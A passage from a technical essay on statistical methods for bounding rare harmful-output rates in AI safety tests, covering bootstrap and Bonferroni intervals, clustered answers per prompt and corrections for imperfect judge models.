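Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and Koike (2020), in *Nearly optimal central limit theorem and bootstrap approximations in high dimensions*, improved the dependence on $n$ for categories that are not too strongly related. If no score is more than $B$ standard deviations from its mean, the error of the normal approximation is at most

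$$\frac{C\,B\,(\log d)^{3/2}\log n}{\lambda\sqrt n}.$$

Here $C$ is a universal constant and $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. This eigenvalue is 1 if the categories are independent and 0 if one category's score is an exact linear function of the others. With probability at least $1-1/d$, a bound of the same form holds for the multiplier bootstrap. The paper also constructs distributions with very many categories for which the error is at least a constant times $B(\log d)^{3/2}/\sqrt n$, so a bound this general must include the factor $B$.

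For rare harms, $B$ is large. To give every category a variance of 1, we divide its scores by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and a harmful output then lies

$$\frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt p}$$

standard deviations above the mean. At a rate of 0.5%, this is 14.1. Both theorems contain $B/\sqrt n$ or a power of it, and $B^2/n$ is about $1/(np)$. Apart from the logarithms, the expected harmful count again takes the place of the number of items.

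The table shows both bounds for 20 independent categories at a rate of 0.5%. Neither paper gives a value for $C$, so the last column uses $C = 1$ only for illustration.

| Result | Bound at small rates | With 600 outputs | Outputs needed for a bound of 0.05 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 2019 | $C\left(\log^5(dn)/(np)\right)^{1/4}$ | $12.5\,C$ | 2.7 quadrillion |
| 2020 | $C(\log d)^{3/2}\log n/\sqrt{np}$ | $19.1\,C$ | 910 million |

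Neither bound is informative for this test unless $C$ is well below 0.1. The 2020 bound is larger here but shrinks much faster as $n$ grows.

The 2020 paper contains an example close to this one, in which a space is divided into $d$ regions and a random point falls in each with probability $p=1/d$. The paper's condition for the normal approximation to work for all the regional shares together is that $d(\log n)^5/n$ tends to zero. The expected count per region, $n/d$, must therefore grow faster than $(\log n)^5$, which is about 10,700 for 600 outputs.

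These theorems also assume scores rescaled to comparable variances. An evaluator who divides by the standard error has to estimate it, and for rare harms that estimate causes most of the trouble.

### Coverage with 20 independent categories

The exact binomial probabilities are more useful here than the bounds. A category with a rate of 0.5% has a $0.995^{600}$, or 4.9%, chance of producing no harmful outputs. If the 20 categories fail independently, the chance that at least one of them produces none is

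$$1-(1-0.0494)^{20}\approx 64\%.$$

In those tests, at least one interval has an estimated standard error of zero, so it has zero width for any $c$ and misses its true rate. The simultaneous intervals can therefore all contain their true rates in at most 36% of tests. With $c=3.02$, they do so in almost exactly 36%, because every count from 1 to 14 gives an interval that contains the true rate. Widening the intervals from 1.96 to 3.02 standard errors still helps, since 20 ordinary Wald intervals would all contain their true rates only about 1% of the time.

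Doubling the number of outputs makes empty categories uncommon, but coverage remains poor. The next table uses the same rate and the same $c$.

| Outputs | Expected harmful count per category | Chance of an empty category | All 20 intervals correct |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 600 | 3 | 64% | 36% |
| 1,200 | 6 | 5% | 71% |
| 2,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 81% |
| 20,000 | 100 | under 0.01% | 92% |

Even with 100 expected harmful outputs per category, the simultaneous intervals' coverage is 3 percentage points too low. These intervals depend on the tails of each count's distribution, about three standard errors from the mean, where the normal approximation needs more data to be accurate than it does at 1.96 standard errors.

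The maximum itself does not cause the problem. If the evaluator replaces 1.96 with 3.02 in the Wilson interval, all 20 intervals in the 600-output test contain their true rates whenever no category has more than eight harmful outputs. This happens 93% of the time.

### Correlated categories

The bootstrap is easier to justify when categories overlap, because it can find a smaller $c$ from the data, while a correction that ignores correlation always uses about 3.02. If every pair of categories has a correlation of 0.5, the right value is about 2.9, which makes the intervals 4% narrower. At a correlation of 0.9, it is about 2.5, which makes them roughly 18% narrower. Overlap also makes it less likely that at least one category is empty, since the categories tend to be empty in the same tests.

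For rare harms, though, the data contain little information about how much the categories overlap. Two categories with equal small rates have a correlation of 0.5 if about half of the harmful outputs in one are also harmful in the other. With three expected harmful outputs in each, the estimated correlation depends on whether the two categories happen to share one output or two.

### Complicated estimators

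Multipliers are also useful when the quantity being estimated is not a simple rate and has no exact interval. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers prompts that developers have tuned on benchmark questions. If developers try many prompts and report the best score, that score is likely to be too high. The paper's method, SIREN, starts from a fixed shortlist of tuned prompts and a separate set of questions. It repeatedly splits the questions in two, uses one part to weight the prompts, and scores the weighted combination on the other part.

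A question can affect the result through both the weights and the final scores. SIREN approximates each question's total effect with one number, then multiplies each number by a random Gaussian draw. For simultaneous intervals over several systems and tuning budgets, it uses the largest simulated error, as in the harm-category example. The evaluator does not have to rerun the splitting procedure. In one comparison, SIREN took 7.5 milliseconds, while an ordinary bootstrap that reran everything took 281 milliseconds.

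Zhang and co-authors checked the coverage of the individual 95% intervals by simulation. They used 100, 200, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 questions and shortlists of two, five or ten prompts, with 2,000 simulated tests for each combination. Coverage ranged from 93.9% to 95.9%, and from 500 questions upward it stayed within 0.6 percentage points of 95%. Simulation noise alone has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so this is about as close to 95% as the simulation could show.

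But every prompt in that simulation succeeded on roughly half of the questions. The question difficulties were spread evenly between −2 and 2 on a logistic scale and the prompt qualities between 0 and 0.3, which implies average success rates of 50% to 56%. Even the smallest question set, with 100 questions, therefore had about 50 expected successes and 50 expected failures. An evaluator can't assume the 500-question figure holds for a harm with a rate of 0.5%, where 500 outputs contain 2.5 harmful ones on average.

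### Leaving out the standard errors

A simple way to stop an empty category from spoiling the result is to use raw errors instead of dividing them by their standard errors. The evaluator simulates the 95% quantile of the largest raw error, $\max_j\sqrt n\,|\hat p_j-p_j|$, and uses it to give every category the same margin. The margin for an empty category then comes from the other categories' data.

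In the example with 20 equal rates, this works surprisingly well. The common margin is typically about six harmful outputs, or 1.0 percentage point, and all 20 intervals contain their true rates in roughly 98% of tests. A category with no observed harmful outputs gets an upper limit of about 1.0%.

However, the margin depends mostly on the categories with the highest rates. Suppose one category has a rate of 10% and the other 19 have a rate of 0.5%. The 10% category determines the margin, which is about 2.4 percentage points for all 20. Joint coverage is close to 95%, so the intervals are valid. But even when a rare category has no harmful outputs in the test, its upper limit is 2.4%, nearly five times its true rate, so the interval can't show that the rate is below 1%.

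Lopes, Lin and Müller (2018), in *Bootstrapping Max Statistics in High Dimensions*, divide each category's error by $\hat\sigma_j^{\tau}$, where $\tau$ is between 0 and 1. This is a compromise between dividing by the full standard error ($\tau=1$) and not dividing at all ($\tau=0$). Suppose the categories' standard deviations, ranked from largest to smallest, decline at least as fast as some power of their rank, and $\tau$ stays a little below 1. Then the bootstrap's error shrinks almost like $1/\sqrt n$, however many categories there are, because only a few categories with large variances are likely to produce the maximum. The theorem also has conditions on the tails of the scores and on the correlations among the most variable categories.

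This is the best theoretical case for the bootstrap, and it fits harm categories with very unequal rates. It offers little when all 20 rates are equal, because their variances don't decline. Empty categories still get a margin of zero for any $\tau$ above 0, and Lopes and co-authors say that such intervals can't be used. For data that fall into many cells, they prove their result only for cells whose observed share is at least $\sqrt{\log(n)/n}$. With 600 outputs, a harm category would need 62 harmful ones to qualify. A category with a rate of 0.5% would need about 527,000 outputs before its expected share reached the threshold.

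Their simulation uses a less strict rule that includes every cell with at least five observations. With 1,000 cells of very unequal size, joint coverage was 93.7% for 500 observations and 94.4% for 1,000 observations, compared with 92.7% and 93.1% when $\tau$ was 1. In the harm-category example, the same rule would keep about four of the 20 categories, those that happened to have the most harmful outputs, and give no interval for the rest.

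Their method of choosing $\tau$ causes another problem for rare harms. They try several values and keep the one that gives the smallest average interval width, usually $\tau$ of about 0.8. Zero-width intervals lower this average. With 20 equal rates of 0.5%, the average margin is about 0.8 percentage points with full division and 1.0 with no division, so under this rule they would reject no division, the only setting that protects empty categories.

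### Simulations with smaller rates

More relevant evidence comes from Arawjo's simulations for evalstats, a Python package that chooses statistical methods for small AI evaluations. For yes/no scores, they used twelve true rates between 2% and 98%, with 2,000 simulated tests per setting. The results below are for nominal 95% intervals around a single rate.

| Method | Average coverage | Lowest coverage in any setting |
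|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% |
| Bootstrap divided by simulated standard errors | 74.5% | 16.6% |
| Smooth bootstrap | 84.9% | 16.6% |
| Wald | 82.6% | 16.6% |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% |

The ordinary bootstrap's coverage rises from 69% with 15 items to 91% with 100. Three bootstrap methods and the Wald interval have exactly the same worst result, which suggests that the collapse at zero causes all four. With ten items and a true rate of 2%, for example, 82% of tests contain no positive score, so coverage can't exceed about 18%. The bootstrap that divides by simulated standard errors does worst on average, although it is meant to correct for skewness.

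Arawjo also tested simultaneous intervals for the differences between 3 to 20 systems that answer the same questions. On yes/no scores, when the systems truly differed, a bootstrap based on the maximum statistic averaged 86% joint coverage, with only 3% in the worst setting. The Šidák correction, which raises the confidence level of each interval just enough for independent comparisons, averaged 98% and never fell below 92% in the same simulations. Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction for tests with fewer than 100 items, and found that the maximum-statistic bootstrap gets closer to its stated coverage at around 200 items. These figures are for differences between systems, so they don't transfer directly to harm categories, but the bootstrap fails on sparse yes/no data in both cases.

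*Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024), which ranks political parties by their vote shares, reports a similar failure. Simultaneous bootstrap intervals for the differences between shares had coverage well below their stated level when samples or shares were small. The ranks derived from them were still reliable, because the intervals usually indicated the correct sign of each difference even when they did not contain its true value. An evaluator might therefore be able to use the bootstrap to rank harm categories, but not to set an upper limit on each category's rate.

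### Exact limits with a Bonferroni correction

A much simpler method works at any sample size. The chance that at least one of 20 limits is wrong can't exceed the sum of their separate error rates, whatever the correlation between categories. The Bonferroni correction uses this fact and divides the 5% error rate by 20, so that each category gets an exact limit with an error rate of 0.25%. For a category with no harmful outputs, the one-sided limit is

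$$1-0.0025^{1/n}\approx\frac{6}{n},$$

or 0.99% with 600 outputs. This is twice the $3/n$ from the rule of three for a single rate. The cost grows slowly with the number of categories, because the numerator is $\ln(20d)$. It is 5.3 for ten categories, 6.0 for 20 and 7.6 for 100.

The next table compares upper limits in the 600-output test. The first three methods are two-sided, and the last is one-sided, with the whole error rate assigned to the upper limit.

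| Harmful outputs in the category | Bootstrap, divided by standard errors | Bootstrap, undivided | Clopper-Pearson with Bonferroni | Exact one-sided with Bonferroni |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% | 1.11% | 0.99% |
| 1 | 0.67% | 1.2% | 1.49% | 1.36% |
| 3 | 1.37% | 1.5% | 2.11% | 1.97% |
| 6 | 2.23% | 2.0% | 2.93% | 2.76% |

The exact (Clopper-Pearson) limits are higher than the bootstrap's in every category where the test finds a harmful output. But all 20 exact intervals contain their true rates in at least 95% of tests, whatever those rates are, and in about 98% when every rate is 0.5%. The exact limit for a category with no harmful outputs in the test also stays the same if another category has a rate of 10%, while the undivided bootstrap's limit more than doubles.

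The correction ignores correlation, so its limits are looser than necessary when categories overlap heavily. For independent categories the excess is tiny, since the Šidák correction would lower the limit for an empty category only from $5.99/n$ to $5.97/n$.

Showing that all 20 rates are below 1 in 1,000 takes 5,989 outputs if no category has any harmful ones, compared with 2,995 for a single category. Even a model with a rate of 1 in 10,000 in every category has only about a 1 in 160,000 chance of passing this test, if the categories are independent. A tester who allows up to five harmful outputs per category needs about 15,200 outputs, and the same model passes 91% of the time.

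If AILuminate's private prompts were split evenly, each hazard category would have 1,000. A category with no violating responses would still have a Bonferroni-corrected upper confidence limit of 0.55%, so the test could not show that every category meets the top grade's 0.1% threshold.

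## Many answers to the same prompt

Writing and checking a new prompt usually takes more work than generating another answer to an old one, so evaluators sometimes enlarge a test by generating many answers to each prompt. A test with 300 prompts and 100 answers to each has 30,000 outputs, but they are not independent items, because some prompts produce harmful answers far more often than others.

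### How unevenly harm is spread

Angell and colleagues sent five open models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, with no jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's safeguards). They first took one greedy answer per prompt, where the model always picks the most likely next token. They then drew 10,000 answers per prompt at temperature 1.0, where the model picks each token at random according to its own probabilities. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1, and they counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful.

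| Model | Prompts with a harmful greedy answer | Prompts with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These numbers could not plausibly arise if every prompt had the same rate of harmful answers. For 74% of prompts to yield harm within 10,000 answers from Llama-3.1-8B, that shared rate would have to be about 0.0135%. Sampling one answer per prompt would then give an average of 0.04 harmful answers across the whole prompt set, but the greedy answers included about five. Greedy decoding favours likely tokens, so it should make such rare outputs even less common. Olmo-3-7B never gave a harmful answer to 82% of the prompts, and the rule of three gives an upper 95% confidence limit of about 0.03% on the rate for each of those prompts.

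Small changes in wording can also change the harmful-output rate. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ordinary ways each. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated rate was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 rewrites.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that classifying prompts as safe or unsafe from a single answer misclassifies 7.6% of them, and recommends at least three answers per prompt. That may be enough for prompts that a model often refuses but also often complies with. But if a prompt produces a harmful answer 10% of the time, three answers will all be harmless in 73% of tests.

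### Two rates and two sample sizes

An answer to prompt $i$ is harmful with probability $q_i$. The fixed-prompt rate is the average of $q_i$ over the prompts in the test. The population rate, which is the harmful-output rate $p$, is the average over the whole population of prompts. These correspond to what NIST calls benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy.

The same number estimates both. Latif and colleagues, for example, define their estimate as the average over prompts of each prompt's own share of unsafe answers. Its error depends on the target, though. With $n$ prompts and $m$ answers to each, its variance around the population rate is

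$$\frac1n\left(\operatorname{Var}(q)+\frac{E[q(1-q)]}{m}\right).$$

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the first term data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and the second prediction noise, which comes from the randomness of the answers. An estimate of the fixed-prompt rate has only prediction noise, so the total number of answers, $nm$, sets its precision. An estimate of the population rate also has data noise, which only more prompts can reduce.

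Wang considers the fixed-prompt rate the right target only when the particular questions matter, as in a driving test with published questions. They also matter to a developer who checks that an updated model still refuses the same list of requests. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) give a more general rule in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* A cluster is a group of related observations, here all the answers to one prompt. Researchers should adjust for clustering if they sampled their clusters from a larger population. Users will write prompts that no evaluator has tried, so a claim about deployment needs the adjustment.

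Published results can leave it unclear whether a rate is per prompt or per response. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response more harmful than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts. The exact 95% interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic drew five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and Kaur points out that the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. Each of the four prompts could have had between one and five, so the observed rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.22%.

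*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) draws repeated answers to about 90 prompts, five in each of 18 risk categories, and treats every answer as an independent trial. Broadwater warns that shared server conditions could correlate the answers and make the uncertainty estimates too optimistic. For a claim about a whole category, the small number of prompts is a bigger problem. Even if all five prompts in a category were perfectly safe, the 95% upper limit on the category's share of unsafe prompts would be 45%.

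### 300 prompts with 100 answers each

Suppose 1% of the prompts in a population are vulnerable. Each answer to a vulnerable prompt has a 10% chance of being harmful, and the other prompts never produce harmful answers. The population rate of harmful answers is then 1 in 1,000. With 300 prompts and 100 answers to each, the expected harmful count is 30, which would be enough for a fairly reliable Wilson interval if the outputs were independent. But the test contains only three vulnerable prompts on average, and it has a 4.9% chance ($0.99^{300}$) of containing none.

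The table compares ways to design the test. The fifth column gives the number of independent outputs that would have the same standard error.

| Prompts | Answers to each | Total outputs | Standard error, in percentage points | Equivalent independent outputs | Chance of no harmful output |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 0.183 | 300 | 74% |
| 300 | 10 | 3,000 | 0.079 | 1,586 | 14% |
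| 300 | 100 | 30,000 | 0.060 | 2,775 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 10,000 | 3 million | 0.057 | 3,024 | 4.9% |
| 30,000 | 1 | 30,000 | 0.018 | 30,000 | under 0.01% |

The first few answers to each prompt help a lot, since a single answer usually doesn't reveal that a prompt is vulnerable. Further answers add very little. Going from 100 to 10,000 answers per prompt requires nearly three million more outputs and lowers the standard error by 4%.

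Kaur gives the usual formula for this loss, the design effect $1+(m-1)r$, where $m$ is the number of answers per prompt and $r$ is the intra-cluster correlation, or the correlation between two answers to the same prompt. Dividing the number of outputs by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent outputs. Here $r$ is 0.099 and the design effect is 10.8. However large $m$ gets, answers to 300 prompts are never equivalent to more than $300/r$, or about 3,030, independent outputs.

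An evaluator who ignores the clustering gets an interval that is much too narrow. A Wilson interval that treats the 30,000 outputs as independent contains the population rate only if 20 to 40 of them are harmful. One vulnerable prompt typically produces about 10 harmful outputs and five produce about 50, so the interval's coverage is only 43.5%.

The upper limits for the two rates differ most when all 30,000 outputs are harmless. For the fixed-prompt rate, the chance of this result is the product of the 300 prompts' chances of giving only harmless answers. For a given average rate, this product is largest when all the prompts have the same rate, so the exact limit for 30,000 independent outputs, 0.01%, remains valid. For the population rate, the chance that one prompt gives only harmless answers is the average of $(1-q)^m$. For a given $p$, this average is largest, at $1-p$, when some prompts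 always produce harm and the others never do. The chance that all outputs are harmless can therefore be as high as $(1-p)^{300}$, however many answers the evaluator draws per prompt, and the upper limit is 0.99%.

The same clean test supports a limit of 1 in 10,000 for these prompts, but about 1 in 100 for prompts like them. In this example, 4.9% of tests include no vulnerable prompt, and an evaluator who reported the first figure as a population limit after one of those tests would be wrong by a factor of ten.

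### The Berry-Esseen bound for prompt averages

The Berry-Esseen theorem requires independent scores, so we have to apply it to the 300 prompt averages instead of the 30,000 answers. In the example, the moment ratio of a prompt average is 11.1, and the general constant of 0.4690 gives a bound of

$$\frac{0.4690\times 11.1}{\sqrt{300}}\approx 0.30.$$

Treating the answers as independent would give 0.075. Without that assumption, the evaluator would need about 4,800 prompts with 100 answers each to reach 0.075.

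More answers per prompt can't bring the bound down to 0.075 either. As $m$ grows, each prompt's average approaches either 0 or 0.1, so in the limit the bound for two-valued scores applies, with the share of vulnerable prompts, $v$, in place of the harmful-output rate. For small $v$, this bound is about $0.41/\sqrt{nv}$, so it depends on the expected number of vulnerable prompts, $nv$, just as the bound for independent items depended on the expected harmful count. In the example, $nv=3$ and the bound is 0.23.

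### Clustered standard errors

Miller recommends clustered standard errors for related questions. If $s_{i,c}$ is the $i$th score in cluster $c$, $\bar s$ the overall average and $N$ the total number of scores, the formula is

$$\sqrt{SE^2+\frac1{N^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s)}.$$

The extra term sums the products of deviations within each cluster. It is large when scores in a cluster tend to be high or low together, and close to zero when the scores are unrelated. If every prompt has the same number of answers, the formula reduces to the standard deviation of the prompt averages divided by $\sqrt n$.

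Miller computed clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the questions gave only about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in several languages, and 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H.

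Prompts can form clusters too, because many benchmarks build them from a few templates. This affects how Angell and colleagues tested their forecasts of the worst harm on "unseen queries", for which they randomly split the 7,725 rewrites into 30% for estimation and 70% for checking. If they split by rewrite, as their description suggests, the estimation set included about seven or eight wordings of almost every original request. In that case, the forecasts were accurate for new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting harm on new requests.

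Clustered standard errors fix most of the problem in the 300-prompt example, raising interval coverage from 43.5% to about 86%. In nearly all of the remaining misses, the upper limit is too low. If no prompt produces harm, the estimate and its clustered standard error are both zero. If exactly one does, the standard error is almost equal to the estimate, so the upper limit is just under three times the estimate. That limit reaches the true rate only if the one prompt gives at least 11 harmful answers out of 100. With 10,000 answers per prompt, coverage is still about 85%.

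A related failure occurs in economic studies where only a few groups, or clusters, receive a treatment. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) warns that with one treated cluster, the standard error can easily be too small by a factor of five or more, though the problem often fades fairly quickly as the number of treated clusters rises. The normal approximation in *Inference with few treated units* (2025) requires many treated and many untreated units, so adding untreated units doesn't make up for having few treated ones. Likewise, an evaluator learns nothing about how much the vulnerable prompts differ from each other by collecting thousands of answers to harmless prompts.

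### Beta-binomial models

Bowyer and colleagues tested clustered standard errors by simulation. They drew an overall success rate $\theta$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and a number $d$ that controls how similar the clusters are. Each cluster got its own rate from a Beta$(d\theta,\,d(1-\theta))$ distribution, and its questions succeeded or failed independently at that rate. With 3 to 100 questions in total, only a Bayesian interval based on the clustered model had the right coverage, while the ordinary and clustered Gaussian intervals did not.

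That model is hierarchical, with one layer for the clusters' rates and another for the answers. After averaging over the unknown cluster rates, the number of successes in each cluster follows a beta-binomial distribution, which is more spread out than a binomial. The intra-cluster correlation is $1/(d+1)$. To compute the interval, Bowyer and colleagues draw 10,000 pairs of $\theta$ and $d$ from the prior, weight each pair by its likelihood given the data, and take the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the weighted values of $\theta$.

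Without changes, the published code would work badly for rare harms. The prior for $\theta$ is uniform, so only about ten of the 10,000 draws fall below 1 in 1,000. The prior for $d$ is exponential with mean 1, so only about one draw has a correlation as low as the 0.099 in the 300-prompt example. An evaluator would need either many more draws or priors that put far more weight on small rates and weak correlations.

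Bowyer and colleagues also generated data from other distributions of $\theta$, and coverage stayed close to ideal. But the clusters' rates still followed a Beta distribution in every case, and the rates of real prompts may not. If the rates follow a Beta distribution with the same average and intra-cluster correlation as in the 300-prompt example, 300 prompts with 100 answers each have a 0.1% chance of producing no harmful output. In the example, where every vulnerable prompt has a rate of 10%, the chance is 4.9%, about 50 times as high.

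A test that finds no harmful outputs contains no information about how harm clusters, so the upper limit depends heavily on which distribution the evaluator assumes.

| Target and assumption | 95% upper limit after 30,000 harmless answers |
|---|---:|
| These 300 prompts, no assumption | 0.010% |
| Population, Beta-distributed rates with correlation 0.099 | 0.043% |
| Population, every vulnerable prompt has a rate of 10% | 0.099% |
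| Population, no assumption | 0.99% |

Kaur recommends reporting a beta-binomial interval, or another method that models the dependence, alongside the exact interval. This is good advice when a test finds harm in many prompts, because hierarchical models can then do much better than simpler methods. *Incidence Proportions From Random-Effects Meta-Analyses of Rare Events With Large Cluster Heterogeneity* describes a medical simulation with 50 clusters of about 40 observations and a median event rate of 7%. Estimating each cluster's rate and then combining the estimates gave 10% coverage, while a hierarchical logistic regression gave 94%. Those data contained well over a hundred events, spread over most of the clusters. But when only one or two prompts produce harm, the assumed distribution largely determines the interval.

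### When more answers are worth having

The best number of answers depends on what a prompt costs. If preparing a new prompt costs as much as generating $C$ answers, the standard error for a given budget is smallest at

$$m=\sqrt{C\,\frac{E[q(1-q)]}{\operatorname{Var}(q)}}.$$

In the 300-prompt example, the best number of answers per prompt is about 3 when a new prompt costs as much as one answer, and about 30 when it costs as much as 100 answers. If prompts are free, for instance because they come from user logs, one answer per prompt is best.

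Repeated answers are more useful for comparing two models on the same prompts. Similar models tend to find the same questions hard, so much of the data noise cancels in the difference between their scores. Wang finds that the remaining noise is usually mostly prediction noise, which averaging many answers reduces. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, pairing the questions and averaging many answers lowers the smallest significant difference from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4. Repeated answers could also help compare two versions of a model that are vulnerable to the same prompts, if the test includes some of those prompts.

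Setting the temperature to zero removes prediction noise and takes little compute. Miller advises against it unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that temperature, because it changes the model's behaviour and can bias the score. A prompt that yields harm 10% of the time at temperature 1.0 will usually get a harmless answer at temperature zero, so testing the 300 prompts that way would probably produce no harmful outputs.

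For complicated scores, an evaluator can bootstrap whole prompts, keeping all the answers to each prompt drawn. This preserves the correlation between answers to the same prompt without needing a formula for it. It is convenient when prompts have unequal numbers of usable answers, as in the measure by Latif and colleagues that skips missing final answers. Resampling individual answers would ignore that correlation and make the interval too narrow. But the method needs many prompts that produce some harmful answers. If a test has only three, about 5% of the resampled tests contain none of them.

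When few prompts produce harm, a cruder method still gives a valid upper limit. The evaluator counts the prompts with at least one harmful answer and computes an exact upper limit on their share of the population from that count and the number of prompts tested. This share can't be smaller than the harmful-output rate, so the limit also applies to the rate. With three such prompts out of 300, the one-sided 95% limit is about 2.6%. That is 26 times the true rate in the example, but it holds for any distribution of harm over prompts.

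## Harmful outputs labelled by an imperfect judge

All of these intervals assume that the harm labels are correct. In large tests, another language model usually assigns the labels, and it misses some harmful outputs and flags some harmless ones. When almost all outputs are harmless, wrongly flagging even a small fraction of them can produce more false flags than correct ones.

If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, then after 10,000 answers to each prompt, 63% of prompts that never produce a harmful answer would seem to have produced at least one. Angell and colleagues got at least one harmful answer from Olmo-3-7B on 17.9% of their prompts. A false-alarm rate of about 1 in 50,000, spread evenly over the prompts, would produce that figure even if no answer were harmful.

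### The corrected rate

The judge's true-positive rate $t$ is the probability that it flags a harmful output, and its false-positive rate $f$ is the probability that it flags a harmless one. If the harmful-output rate is $p$, the judge flags a share

$$q=tp+f(1-p)$$

of all outputs. Solving for $p$ gives the corrected rate,

$$p=\frac{q-f}{t-f},$$

which works whenever $t$ is larger than $f$.

Suppose a judge with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% labels 10,000 independent outputs, and the harmful-output rate is 0.1%. The judge flags about 109 outputs on average, of which 9 are harmful and 100 are false alarms. An evaluator who reported the flagged rate as the harmful-output rate would overstate it by a factor of about eleven.

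With 109 expected flags, the normal approximation to the flagged count is good, with a Berry-Esseen bound of about 0.04. But the count has a standard deviation of 10.4, which is more than the 9 harmful outputs it contains. Dividing this standard deviation by $10{,}000\times(t-f)$ gives the corrected rate a standard error of 0.117 percentage points, which is larger than the rate itself. The corrected rate is negative in about 18% of tests. The 10,000 judged outputs are only as informative as about 735 correctly labelled ones, even though this calculation assumes that $t$ and $f$ are known exactly.

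### Five errors in the calibration set

In practice the evaluator has to estimate $t$ and $f$ from a calibration set, outputs that both people and the judge have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes intervals that account for the uncertainty from both the test set and the calibration set.

Suppose we estimate the judge's false-positive rate from 500 outputs that people labelled harmless. The judge wrongly flags about five of them, and the corrected rate depends almost entirely on whether it flags four, five or six.

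| False positives among the 500 | Probability | Corrected rate if the test has 109 flags |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 8.4% | 0.77% |
| 3 | 14.0% | 0.55% |
| 4 | 17.6% | 0.33% |
| 5 | 17.6% | 0.10% |
| 6 | 14.7% | −0.12% |
| 7 | 10.5% | −0.35% |
| 8 | 6.5% | −0.58% |

The standard error of the corrected rate rises to 0.51 points, five times the rate. Judging more outputs barely helps, since even an unlimited number would only lower the standard error to 0.50 points. The small-count problem is now in the calibration set, where the expected count is 5, rather than in the test set.

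An error in the judge's true-positive rate matters less, because it changes the corrected rate only proportionally. But estimating the true-positive rate requires harmful examples, and at this harmful-output rate, a random sample of 500 outputs has a 61% chance of containing none.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends reporting the size of the calibration set and how well the judge discriminates, and warns that corrected estimates become unstable when discrimination is poor. That warning isn't enough for rare harms, because the estimate can be unstable even when discrimination looks excellent. In the example, the judge's true-positive rate exceeds its false-positive rate by 89 points, and the estimate is still unstable. The paper also argues that evaluators need a justification for using one calibration set for several models. If the judge's false-positive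 rate is 1.0% on an old model's outputs and 1.1% on a new one's, reusing the old calibration roughly doubles the new model's corrected rate in this example.

### A certification test with judge labels

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turned the correction into a pass/fail test. Let $p_0$ be the highest acceptable rate, $n$ the number of judged outputs, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ the numbers of harmful and harmless outputs in the calibration set. The test first estimates the flagged rate of a model exactly at the threshold,

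$$\hat q_0=\hat f+(\hat t-\hat f)\,p_0,$$

and then passes the model if its observed flagged rate is below

$$\hat q_0-1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat q_0(1-\hat q_0)}{n}+\frac{p_0^2\,\hat t(1-\hat t)}{m_1}+\frac{(1-p_0)^2\hat f(1-\hat f)}{m_0}}.$$

The last two terms under the root make the test stricter when the calibration set is small. The paper's main theorem limits the chance of passing a model at or above the threshold to 5% plus an error of order

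$$\frac1{\sqrt n}+\frac1{\sqrt{m_1}}+\frac1{\sqrt{m_0}}.$$

The proof treats the test statistic as a sum of independent averages of 0s and 1s and applies the Berry-Esseen inequality. The "order of" notation omits a constant that depends on the judge's error rates. As printed, the inequality divides by the cube of the statistic's standard deviation, so if most of the uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate $f$, the constant grows like $f^{-3/2}$ as $f$ falls. Keeping the third moments in the numerator reduces this growth to the usual $1/\sqrt f$. The next table uses this sharper version with Schulz's constant, 500 harmless calibration outputs, and enough judged outputs that only the calibration error matters.

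| False-positive rate | Expected errors among the 500 | Hidden factor | Bound on the error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% | 125 | 1.4 | 0.026 |
| 5% | 25 | 4.2 | 0.076 |
| 1% | 5 | 9.9 | 0.18 |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 31.6 | 0.58 |

If the judge has a false-positive rate of 1%, the theorem allows a false-pass rate of up to about 23%, rather than 5%. The guarantee is weaker for a better judge because its errors are rarer.

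The real false-pass rate is much lower. In the running example, with $p_0$ set to 0.1% and the true-positive rate known, a model exactly at the threshold passes about 1.8% of the time. A model is most likely to pass wrongly when the calibration set overstates $f$, but a high $\hat f$ also widens the safety margin. The test's main weakness at this threshold is that almost no model passes, since even one that never produces a harmful output passes only 2.9% of the time.

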